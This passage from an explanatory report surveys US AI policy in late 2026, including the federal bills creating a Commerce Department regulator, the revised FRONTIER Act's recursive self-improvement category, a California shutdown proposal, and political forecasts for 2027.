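| Policy on the table in Congress | One framework, from Blumenthal and Hawley | Several drafted bills |
| Strongest federal action | A duty to report on the largest models | A forced halt to access to one model |
| AI as an election issue | Not tested | More than 130 races |
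| Federal statute on catastrophic risk | None | None |

Some of the later evidence is stronger because it involves an actual event. In 2023 politicians had to rely on predictions about what AI might do, but by August 2026 they could point to the break-in. Barnett's critics on LessWrong had doubted that governments would respond to anything short of a disaster, yet the break-in prompted detailed proposals even though it was far less serious than that.

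Politicians also had far more detailed policy to choose from than in the spring of 2023. By 4 December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) could compare three federal bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, much like the licences Altman had recommended to the Senate in 2023. None would override stronger state laws, though Congress had tried to override them the year before.

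These texts also deal with catastrophe more directly than most of what Congress considered in 2023. The revised FRONTIER Act adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor without human help. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report for California's governor that went further, recommending that the state be able to cap such self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start work on it with the legislature in January.

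Political attention to AI risk in 2026 has not yet proved more lasting than in 2023, since the break-in was less than five months old at the start of December. When Barnett said in November 2023 that society was paying attention, GPT-4 had been out for more than seven months, and public interest in extinction had already faded. The commentator Nate Silver thought the big change was still to come. In November he predicted with "medium confidence" that one major AI disruption to banking or aviation would shift the window very rapidly.

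Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, so this prediction can be checked soon. If Democrats end up with 56 Senate seats, as seemed possible the morning after the election, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, as well as Trump's signature.
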